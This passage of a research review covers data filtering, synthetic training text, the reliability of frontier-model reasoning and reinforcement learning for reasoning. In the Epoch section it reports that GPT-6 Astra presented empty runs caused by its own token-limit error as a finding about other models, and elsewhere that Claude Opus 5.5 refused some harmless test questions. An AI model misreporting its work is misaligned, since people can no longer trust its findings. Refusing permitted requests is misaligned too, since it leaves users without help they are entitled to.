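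Here n_j is the number of examples the model has trained on by the end of pass j, counting repeats. The constant b measures how useful the pool is, and is more negative for better data. The half-life τ is the number of repeats after which the pool is half as useful, a is a scaling constant, and d is the error that no amount of data removes.

Suppose a strict filter keeps 10 million examples with b = −0.18 and a half-life of two passes. A looser filter keeps the same 10 million plus three poorer pools of equal size, and the resulting 40 million have an average b of −0.14. Under the law, merging four equal pools quadruples the half-life to eight passes. The calculation uses a = 1 and d = 0 and counts examples in millions.

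The first pass over the strict selection brings the error to 0.66 (10^−0.18). By the second pass, the exponent b is −0.127, so doubling the number of examples seen multiplies the error by 0.92 (2^−0.127). By the eighth, b is −0.016 and the error barely changes.

| Examples seen | Strict filter: passes | Strict filter: error | Loose filter: passes | Loose filter: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 0.66 | ¼ | 0.72 |
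| 40 million | 4 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 80 million | 8 | 0.56 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 160 million | 16 | 0.56 | 4 | 0.50 |

The strict filter is better for short training and worse for long training, so no single cut-off is right for every length of training. Goyal and colleagues saw the same reversal in practice. They compared training on a pool of 128 million captioned images with training on the tenth of it kept by a popular filter. The model trained on filtered data was 7.5 percentage points ahead after 128 million examples, but behind after about 450 million, when it had seen each filtered example about 35 times.

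They fitted the law to models that learn to match images with captions, and part of the law depends on that task. These models learn by comparing each image with many captions. Merging pools multiplies the possible comparisons, which is why it lengthens the half-life so much. The same trade-off applies to language models, but with different numbers.

### What happens with much more compute

DataComp-LM ranked ten datasets almost the same at 2.8 billion parameters as at 6.9 billion, with a correlation of 0.98, which suggests that good filters stay good as models grow. But at every scale the raw pool held about 57 tokens for each token used in training, so even a very strict filter left nearly enough data for a single pass. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether strict filtering becomes a disadvantage when data runs out.

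The benchmark-matching study varied the strictness of its filter and found that larger budgets favour looser ones even without repetition. Its fitted rule for the best percentage of text to keep is

$$F = 4\times10^{-5}\times C^{0.25}$$

where C is the training compute in FLOPs, the number of basic arithmetic operations. The rule gives 4% at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 13% at 10²² and 22% at 10²³. The likely reason is that a larger model can learn something from messy pages that would only confuse a small one. Taken at face value, the rule reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is within reach of today's largest training runs. That would not vindicate raw text, because the pool had already gone through cleaning and included rewritten pages. The study also warns that the rule may bend as it nears 100%.

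Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared filtered text with completely unfiltered text. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, including all non-English text, and made five filtered versions of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text for as long as it helped, and compared the best results regardless of how much compute was used.

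For the smallest model (15 million parameters), most of the five filtered versions stayed ahead of the raw crawl sample. From 330 million parameters upwards, the raw sample eventually beat all five. The comparison used next-token loss on three cleaner collections, including FineWeb-Edu, which consists of educational pages, and the pattern held on each.

Mohri and colleagues also added documents whose words they had shuffled into random order. With enough training, a large model (330 million parameters) did better with most amounts of this text than without it. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" destroys the grammar but still leaves "France" near "Paris".

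They don't expect models to be as tolerant of fluent falsehoods. A model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that it is, which fits Krestnikov's finding that consistent errors survive training. Mohri and colleagues argue that such text is rare. They had a language model check web pages that matched astronomy questions from MMLU. On average, it found 2.03 pages per question that supported the right answer and 0.14 that refuted it. This is somewhat reassuring about exam facts, but less so about popular misconceptions.

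The result seems to contradict Fang and colleagues' because the two teams asked different questions. Fang and colleagues fixed the number of training tokens and went through the larger collection only once. Mohri and colleagues repeated both datasets until repetition stopped helping. Fang and colleagues had predicted that the strict selection would lose in that situation.

Mohri and colleagues project that, for the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, training on the raw text would overtake training on text selected by a rule-based filter at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, a two-thousandth of that, and still expect filtering to matter for any run that developers can now afford. The projection is uncertain because it extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a crawl 24,000 times as large.

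Measured by next-token loss, filtering seems to save compute, and the saving is very large at current budgets. This supports the claim that chosen data does more with the same compute, but counts against the stronger claim that training on raw text could never reach the same loss.

Good data does not remove the need for quantity. In *L20-Edu-135M*, Li (2026) trained a model with 135 million parameters on 13 billion carefully chosen tokens, and it scored 41.5% on six benchmarks. Two other models of the same size scored 47.7% with 600 billion tokens and 49.2% with two trillion. Their training data had also been selected, so the comparison illustrates the value of more good text, though the models differed in other ways.

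### Rewriting the web

If good text is scarce, developers can make more of it. The most common method is to have a language model restate a web page in a more useful form, such as a clear explanation or a set of questions and answers. Because the facts still come from the page, the rewritten collection can keep much of the web's variety.

In Nemotron-CC, the second pool in the benchmark-matching study, 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are rewritten. Its developers had a model rewrite the worst pages once and the best ones in five styles. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this pool without further filtering averaged 64.9 on the ten benchmarks, against 63.3 for the pool without rewriting. The two pools also differed in how their makers removed duplicates. The researchers did not remove test questions from Nemotron-CC, because a search for matching strings of words can't find a question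 that a model has rephrased.

A common objection to synthetic data is model collapse, the degradation that occurs when models train on the output of earlier models. Hugging Face, an AI company, ran 90 experiments on the prompts, models and source texts used for rewriting, and calls it a misconception that synthetic pretraining text must cause collapse. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that rewritten text caused no degradation at foreseeable scales, but that mixtures containing textbook-style text generated from scratch by a model did show the patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. This is a reason for caution about the phi approach in particular. Someone also has to list the topics for such textbooks, and the list will miss some that users expect a model to cover.

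*SYNTH* is an attempt to keep generated text tied to sources. Its makers expanded 50,000 important Wikipedia articles into exercises, worked solutions and other kinds of writing, and trained small models on the result. The collection includes reasoning traces, but whether the reasoning generalises is a separate question.

Rewriting also has to work better than repeating the original pages, which takes less compute. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of related documents so that it could write a new document from an old one. They then pretrained on the originals and the new documents together, which worked better than repeating the originals. The extra text came from relations within the same corpus, so the gain did not depend on knowledge from a stronger model.

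DatologyAI, a commercial data curation company, reports that its rewriting system, *BeyondWeb*, substantially outperforms the best public pretraining datasets. According to The Decoder, the system is not freely available for research, so outsiders can't easily check how much of the advantage comes from rewriting.

### Scores that say little about the three abilities

Most of these experiments measure what a model knows, usually with multiple-choice questions or short answers. ARC and MMLU require some reasoning, but a higher average doesn't show whether a model would still be right if someone changed the numbers in a question or asked the same question five times. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on their filtered text did less well at mathematics and code than at understanding language, and they leave combining that text with mathematics and code data to future work.

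There is almost no evidence on continual learning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their final model to follow instructions and found that it kept most of its benchmark performance. This result covers only one model after one round of fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the choice of pretraining text made forgetting less likely.

Li and colleagues also name safety as an area for future work. The closest evidence comes from Penedo and colleagues, who measured how well their two models predicted text from different parts of the web. The model trained on educational pages was generally worse at predicting posts from 4chan and Gab, two forums known for abusive content. It was also worse at predicting tweets in African American English, the kind of side effect Bender and colleagues had warned about. A model that is worse at predicting abuse might be less likely to produce it, but the experiment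 did not test how either model responds to requests for harmful help.

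## How reliably do the strongest models reason?

By late 2026 there is no serious doubt that the strongest models can reason. They have helped to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, gives the score as 97.6%, and either figure leaves almost no room for that tier to measure further improvement.

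A model that can solve a hard problem may still get an easy one wrong now and then, which matters to anyone who wants to leave it unsupervised. To measure how often this happens, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, 316 with an image and 228 in text only (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

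The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change the names, the order of the clauses or the picture but require the same skill. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without a search engine or other tools.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 attempts in a family right, with four attempts at each of the four questions. Kelly and colleagues estimated it from the six runs. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is

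$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A model that answers a question correctly all six times scores 100% on it. One wrong answer lowers the score to 5/15, or 33%, and two lower it to 1/15, or 7%. The family score multiplies the scores of its four questions, so a single wrong answer on one of them cuts the family score to a third.

These are the results for the top five models:

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question, all right | All 16 attempts in a family right |
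|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The last column averages 85.8%. Small differences on one attempt become large ones over 16 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, in twelfth place, trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points in the first column and 29.4 points in the last.

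The top models' errors mostly recur on particular questions. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers in a family right 0.97^16 of the time, or about 61%. If it instead always got 97% of questions right and always got the other 3% wrong, only four questions in each family could go wrong, and the figure would be 0.97^4, or about 89%. The observed 86% is much closer to the second figure.

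GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest example. With four attempts at each question, it finds the right answer at least once on 97.9% of them, hardly more than with one attempt. It gets about 11 of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time and almost all the others right every time. Weaker models are more erratic. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions where its answers varied.

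Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely lack the underlying ability, because the top models solve nearly every family at least once. But one success in 16 attempts at four different questions is a very lenient test, and the 11 stubborn questions look more like something the model can't do. The pattern within families supports their conclusion better. A model that lacked a skill should fail most of the questions that need it. Yet among the top 12 models, in between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and got the other three right in all six runs. So the model usually has the skill but fails because of some detail in one question's wording or picture.

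Models often fail on the same detail. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant drew 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three questions drew only 11 in total. Models from different companies may share a weakness, or the question may have a flaw that the checks missed. When Kelly and colleagues had another model review the 5,552 wrong answers, it flagged about 170 (3%) as possibly right. This hardly affects the weaker models' scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra gave only about 73 wrong answers, so a few bad answer keys could account for a fair part of its remaining error.

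### Most of the errors are errors of seeing

About 73% of the wrong answers come from misperceiving an image. The two largest causes are misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Many wrong answers are only off by one or have a single wrong element. The top nine models get all 16 attempts right 83% to 97% of the time on families without images, and 64% to 89% of the time on families with images.

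This matters for judging reasoning because counting seven keys on a ring of eight is not a mistake of logic. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 98.3% on the mathematical and rule-following questions by the strictest measure. It and two other models score 88.9% on the questions about reasoning and language, but there are only 18 families of these questions, and the confidence interval runs from 72% to 100%. The test is too small to show how reliable the best models are at everyday inference.

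Before answering, these models can write out intermediate steps, and users can choose how much of this they do. More of it helps a lot on some questions and hardly at all on others. At its low setting, Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of 29 tokens before answering. At its high setting it wrote 6,616. The scores are again for all 16 attempts:

| Type of question | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
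| Mathematics and rule-following | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1% | 83.7% |
| Space and position | 67.9% | 73.1% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Writing out the steps lets a model catch a calculation error, but it can't recover information the model missed in the picture. Across the 18 models, extra effort raised scores by an average of 28.5 points on questions with strict constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects. Gemini 4 Neon, however, did no better at its highest effort setting than at its low one, perhaps because it already wrote 787 tokens at the low setting.

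### Two older failures

Concern about fragile reasoning in language models goes back to two findings in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned school-level word problems from a popular benchmark into templates so that they could change the names and numbers. Accuracy fell when they changed only the numbers, which suggested that models had partly memorised the original problems. It fell much further, by up to 65%, when they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis in total, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

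Newer models have largely overcome the first weakness, judging by the mathematical families in the Google test, whose variants make similar changes. This comparison is rough because the questions differ. Newer models still show some of the second weakness. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle without accounting for the changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. We would expect this from the imitation argument, since the web contains the famous riddle many times and the altered one hardly at all.

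Berglund, Tong and colleagues described the other failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). A model that had learned from its training text that A is B often could not give the reverse, that B is A. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Pfeiffer's son. Larger models had the same problem. The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the problem was how training had stored the fact, not their ability to make the inference.

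It is harder to tell how far this has changed. The Tom Cruise example is no longer a good test, because discussions of the curse have repeated the reversed sentence many times on the web. Most of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* supply the information needed to answer them, so high scores don't show that a model can recall learned facts in both directions. A fair test would use obscure facts that appear in the training text in only one order.

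### Are the questions fair, and how would people do?

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models get wrong. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. At least one of seven models had to fail each variant. At the last stage they dropped one variant from every family, choosing one that models found easy if none was faulty. The 85.8% therefore does not measure how reliably models answer everyday questions, on which they would presumably do better.

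The selection doesn't explain everything, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions. The questions exploited weaknesses of earlier models that the newer ones still partly have, rather than weaknesses particular to the newer models.

People also get some of these questions wrong. Four people tried each original question without calculators or other tools. On the 136 originals in the final test, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the score of each of the top five models on one attempt. That figure overstates human accuracy, because the team had removed every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. Before that, the human score was 80.3%.

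No one has measured how often a person gets all 16 attempts right. At a success rate of 90.8% per attempt, it would be about 21% of the time if the person's errors were independent, and about 68% if the person always missed the same questions. The true figure is probably in between. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 70 people answered everyday reasoning questions and later retried the ones they had got wrong. Their second answers matched their first to a moderate degree. So the best models may well be more reliable than an unaided person on this measure, unless human mistakes cluster within families much more than the models' do.

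The more robust finding is that people and models fail on different kinds of questions. People did best on the vision questions (84%, before the removals) and worst on the mathematical and rule-following ones (76%). When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, for example, three of four people added or missed one. Models did best on the mathematical and rule-following questions and worst on the vision ones. A supervisor's sense of which tasks are easy is therefore a poor guide to where a deployed model will fail.

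### Small models and large ones

Developers sell models in tiers, which are a rough proxy for size. Comparing tiers within one generation at least keeps the developer and the period the same.

| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16, mathematics and rule-following | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (large) | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
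| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | 83.6% | 41.6% | 70.3% | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (larger) | 91.7% | 67.6% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (larger still) | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

Large models perform far better than small ones in both vision and mathematics. Small models also make mistakes in simple text procedures that large models now rarely make, sometimes deriving the correct result step by step and then writing down a different one. Of 132 failures in such procedures, 111 came from the smallest models. This is good evidence that something about larger models makes them more consistent, as a defender of scale would expect.

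The trend has exceptions. Opus scores 4.6 points lower than Sonnet, partly because it refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions are harmless. Counting every refusal and cut-off answer as correct narrows the gap to 2.6 points. Google's Gemini 4 Neon also beats Gemini 4 Carbon, which belongs to a higher tier. Once models are fairly large, differences in training seem to matter about as much as the next step up in size. Comparing tiers can't confirm this, though, because a developer may give its small models different data and less post-training as well as fewer parameters.

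### Whole tasks instead of single questions

Real work involves many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, has tested models on tasks taken from its own staff's work and graded the output as it would an employee's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met that standard in November. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

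*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. It explains that the score is the share of the grading criteria that a piece of work meets, and that only 100% would make it safe to hand the task over. A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. The round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

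GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these empty runs as an important finding about what the models could do. This was a failure of reasoning, because Astra was capable of every step but did not consider that its own mistake might have caused the surprising result. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that called for judgement.

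Epoch's test also has a selection effect, because a test that drops tasks as models master them will keep producing failures however good the models become. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who writes about using AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and says its remaining unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The Epoch results fit this fairly well. The Google results fit it less well, since the same model failed at least once in 16 attempts on about a quarter of the families. Mollick's view and the Google results can both be true, because someone who uses a model for writing and analysis will seldom ask it to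 count overlapping keys.

### Why these failures don't isolate scale

None of these results directly tests what scale alone can do, because all 18 models in the Google test and all six in Epoch's are finished products, with chosen pretraining data and extensive post-training. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their contributions. The remaining failures are therefore failures of current practice as a whole, including targeted training. Any evidence they provide against scale is equally evidence against the idea that chosen data and post-training are enough to make reasoning robust.

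The successes are equally hard to attribute to a particular cause. GPT-5.5 got all 16 attempts right on 51.7% of the families, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so on 92.4%. GPT-5.5 was at a disadvantage because it was one of the models used to select the questions, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not, still scored only 54.2%. The improvement to GPT-6.2 Astra is very large for a few versions, but comparing released models can't show what caused it. That would take experiments that change the training data or the rewards and keep the starting model the same.

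Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 attempts right on 8.0% of the families with its intermediate steps switched off, and on 44.7% with them on at high effort. Size can't explain that difference, because the parameters are the same at every effort setting. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training either, since a model may need to be large, or to have learned a great deal from raw text, before writing out its steps helps much.

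## Which training data and rewards make reasoning generalise?

Several teams have run controlled experiments on reasoning. They start from the same model, or train their own from scratch, and change one thing at a time. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Learning from checked answers

The model attempts the same problem several times. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In GRPO, a common version of the method that *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the training program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

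$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

R_i is the reward for attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, A_i is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

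Problem difficulty is therefore crucial. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will succeed at least once in only 8% of groups of eight attempts.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. It rewarded the model for correct final answers, without grading the steps, and the model learned to write long, detailed reasoning. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, these habits arose from the training itself. But DeepSeek started from a large pretrained model, so the result did not show how much of this reasoning the model could already do.

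### Does it add ability or sharpen what is there?

On one view, reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for a large k. If a pretrained model solves a problem 5% of the time, its pass@128 is already 99.9%. If training raises the success rate to 60%, pass@1 grows twelvefold but pass@128 hardly changes. If training adds new ability, the trained model should solve some problems that the pretrained model fails in all 128 attempts.

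Yang Yue and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), found that standard reinforcement learning often raised pass@1 but did not raise pass@k at large k, and sometimes lowered it. No attempt earns a reward on the problems that most need a new way of reasoning.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied where in a solution reinforcement learning makes a difference. The training had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write its solutions again, using the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This replaced only 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with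 the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. With 256 attempts at each problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

So the original model could write nearly all of a good solution once the trained model had made a few decisions for it, but it would not have made those decisions itself. Using the original model's first choice at the same places gave 14.7%, compared with 18.4% using the trained model's choices. Exaggerating the original model's preferences throughout, which is sharpening in the strict sense, added two to four points on easier problems but did not help on AIME. The changed tokens were only 4% of the total, but they affected everything the model wrote after them, and the solutions became almost twice as long.

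There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to simplify logical circuits. After training, the model found short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. The shortcuts it learned also worked with new variable names and on a pattern that the training had never required.

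The two views are closer than they look. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making the model more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts is about 0.5%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, its chance of solving the problem in a single attempt is about 36%.

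### Models trained on nothing but known problems

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary pretrained model has already learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by generating all the training text with a program. The texts are word problems with worked solutions, about animals in zoos, schools in cities or films at festivals. A problem's difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations it requires.

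They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the result were right, which rules out lucky guesses. After pretraining, the models could solve almost any problem in this range within 128 attempts, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20.

Each reinforcement learning run then used about 200,000 problems from a different range of difficulty. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations. On harder problems, training with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by as much as 42%. The gain extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, deeper than any the model had trained on. When the training problems were well inside the original range or far beyond it (17 to 20 operations), the rewards soon stopped rising.

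This would explain why earlier studies disagreed. Those that found only sharpening mostly used ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while those that found new ability used tasks that pretraining had hardly touched. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reports experiments on 12- and 14-billion-parameter models, also argues that the findings can be reconciled.

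Pretraining still mattered a great deal. Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied the proportion of harder problems in the pretraining text while keeping the reinforcement learning the same. A higher proportion always led to a better final model. Reinforcement learning added the most, over 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations, when harder problems made up a fifth of the pretraining text. Above that proportion, it added less because the model had less room to improve.

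They also tested whether reasoning transfers to a new setting. The models learned mostly from zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and met the school setting only rarely. These are the results on school problems:

| School problems in pretraining | Operations in those problems | School problems in reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or 0.1% | 2 | 50% | No transfer |
| 1% | 2 | 50% | Transfer, even to 20 operations |
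| 1% | 2 | None or 1% | Little transfer |
| 1% | 2 | 10% | pass@128 more than 76 points higher |
| 0.1% | 2 to 20 | None | Substantial transfer |

The first two rows show the best-known result. Reinforcement learning could build long solutions in the school setting if pretraining had included a few of the simplest school problems, but not if it had included almost none. The last row shows that 1% is not a fixed threshold, because a tenth as much school text was enough when it included problems of every length. The model then needed no school problems in reinforcement learning.

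### Does the share of examples matter, or their number?

Every model in this experiment trained on 10 billion tokens, so raising the share of school problems from 0.1% to 1% also raised their amount from 10 million tokens to 100 million. The experiment can't show whether the share or the amount made the difference. This matters a lot for the argument about scale, because a larger web crawl raises the number of examples but not their share.

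In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into educational web pages, then asked models for details such as a person's birthplace or employer. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after training on 512 billion tokens in which each biography appeared about 3,000 times. Once the share passed 30%, the model began to learn them in a run one-sixteenth as long.

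Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Training uses that capacity for whatever reduces the average loss most, and in a small model common web patterns take up all of it. Whether the model learns a fact therefore depends on how often the fact appears relative to everything else. In a test with larger models, the team removed half of the biographies so that the rest appeared more often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. They saw the same sudden jump in a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line between two points.

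This weakens one reply to the rare-pattern argument, namely that a large enough corpus will contain enough examples of anything. For a small model, 3,000 repetitions were not enough. But the same experiments give scale a different kind of support, because larger models could learn rarer facts. The frequency that a fact needed fell roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{M^{1.15}}$$

where M is the size of the model. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts that were about 14 times as rare. Adding raw text to a model of fixed size may achieve nothing, while enlarging the model along with the text should eventually work.

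The figures of 20% and 30% don't apply to reasoning. Each biography adds a separate set of facts for the model to store, whereas every worked example of a method teaches the same method. A much smaller share should therefore be enough, as it was for the school problems.

### Rewards need problems that the model can sometimes solve

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that the choice of problems can decide whether a model learns to reason. In the paper's task, the input lists the links of two separate chains of n points in any order and then names a starting point, and the model has to name the last point on the same chain. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a network with a fixed number of layers can't always do this in one step. A single-layer network can do it if it writes down the points along the way.

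Ran-Milo and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer network that is rewarded only for its final answer and begins with a slight preference for moving forwards along a chain. They proved that if a fixed share of the training problems start close to the end of a chain, training finds the step-by-step method in a time proportional to n², and the method works from any starting point. If every problem instead starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the network's behaviour stays almost the same for a time that grows exponentially with n.

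This is because a stray jump makes the final answer a coin toss. Suppose each step has a one-in-five chance of landing at a random point on either chain. A walk of five steps avoids this 33% of the time, so the reward partly reflects whether the steps were good. A walk of 50 steps avoids it about once in 70,000 tries, so the reward is almost pure noise.

The team then trained a real 3-billion-parameter model to solve systems of equations of increasing complexity. After training only on level 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level and had stopped improving. Training on an even mixture of levels 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%. A mixture of levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although the model had never trained on problems as hard as those in the test. Training on only very easy problems failed.

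In the word-problem experiments, by contrast, training on easy problems added no new ability, because the model could already solve them. The two results agree if "easy" means easy for a particular model. Training helps when the model can solve the problems some of the time, and for an unfamiliar task those may be very simple problems.

A right answer can also follow from bad reasoning, and a reward for the answer alone reinforces that reasoning too. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tried a reward that gave 20% weight to the answer and 80% to the correctness of the steps, which raised pass@1 by 4% to 5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Their program could check every step because it had generated the problems, but such checks are rarely possible for ordinary questions. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a second model can work out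 the answer from the written reasoning alone, and concludes that rewarding answers does not ensure this.

Skills learned on artificial problems can carry over to real ones. Han and colleagues had left this in doubt when they proposed training on artificial tasks first. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on questions about invented facts made models better at real questions that require combining several facts. The training text shared no facts with the tests, so memorisation can't explain the gain. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) finds that, among artificial logic tasks with the same number of reasoning steps, training on those in a richer logical language improved real benchmark scores more.

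### When should a model first see worked reasoning?

If reinforcement learning can only build on what a model sometimes does, developers can prepare the model with other training first. Zhang, Neubig and Yue gave every model the same extra compute after pretraining. For some models they used all of it on reinforcement learning, and for others they used part of it on mid-training with worked solutions to problems of 11 to 14 operations. The combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. But in a further test with larger compute budgets, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128 on those problems. Mid-training may therefore have reduced the compute needed to reach the same range of solutions without being the only way to reach it.

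This kind of preparation may also explain why some well-known models respond to reinforcement learning much better than others. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Gandhi and colleagues in which a model had stopped improving under reinforcement learning. After further pretraining on text rich in particular reasoning habits, reinforcement learning improved the model again.

At a much larger scale, the NVIDIA-led study *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One model trained only on general data, made up of filtered web text, mathematics and code. For the others, 20% of the text was question-and-answer data with worked reasoning. The team then put the general model and the best of the others through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the general model averaged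 37.9% on eight benchmarks, and the other model averaged 56.7%. On the 2024 AIME problems, they scored 12% and 45%.

Even with twice as much fine-tuning data, the general model averaged 34.0% after fine-tuning, compared with 37.3% for the weakest model trained early on reasoning data and 51.0% for the strongest.

This is good evidence that early reasoning data helps, but weaker evidence that later training can't replace it. The other models had seen 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining, and doubling a fine-tuning set of 4.8 million examples probably doesn't make up for that. Post-training may also have harmed the general model. Its average score on MMLU and a harder version of it fell from 47% after pretraining to 39% after post-training, while the score of the model pretrained with reasoning data rose from 54% to 65%. The test format changed in between, which may explain part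 of these shifts.

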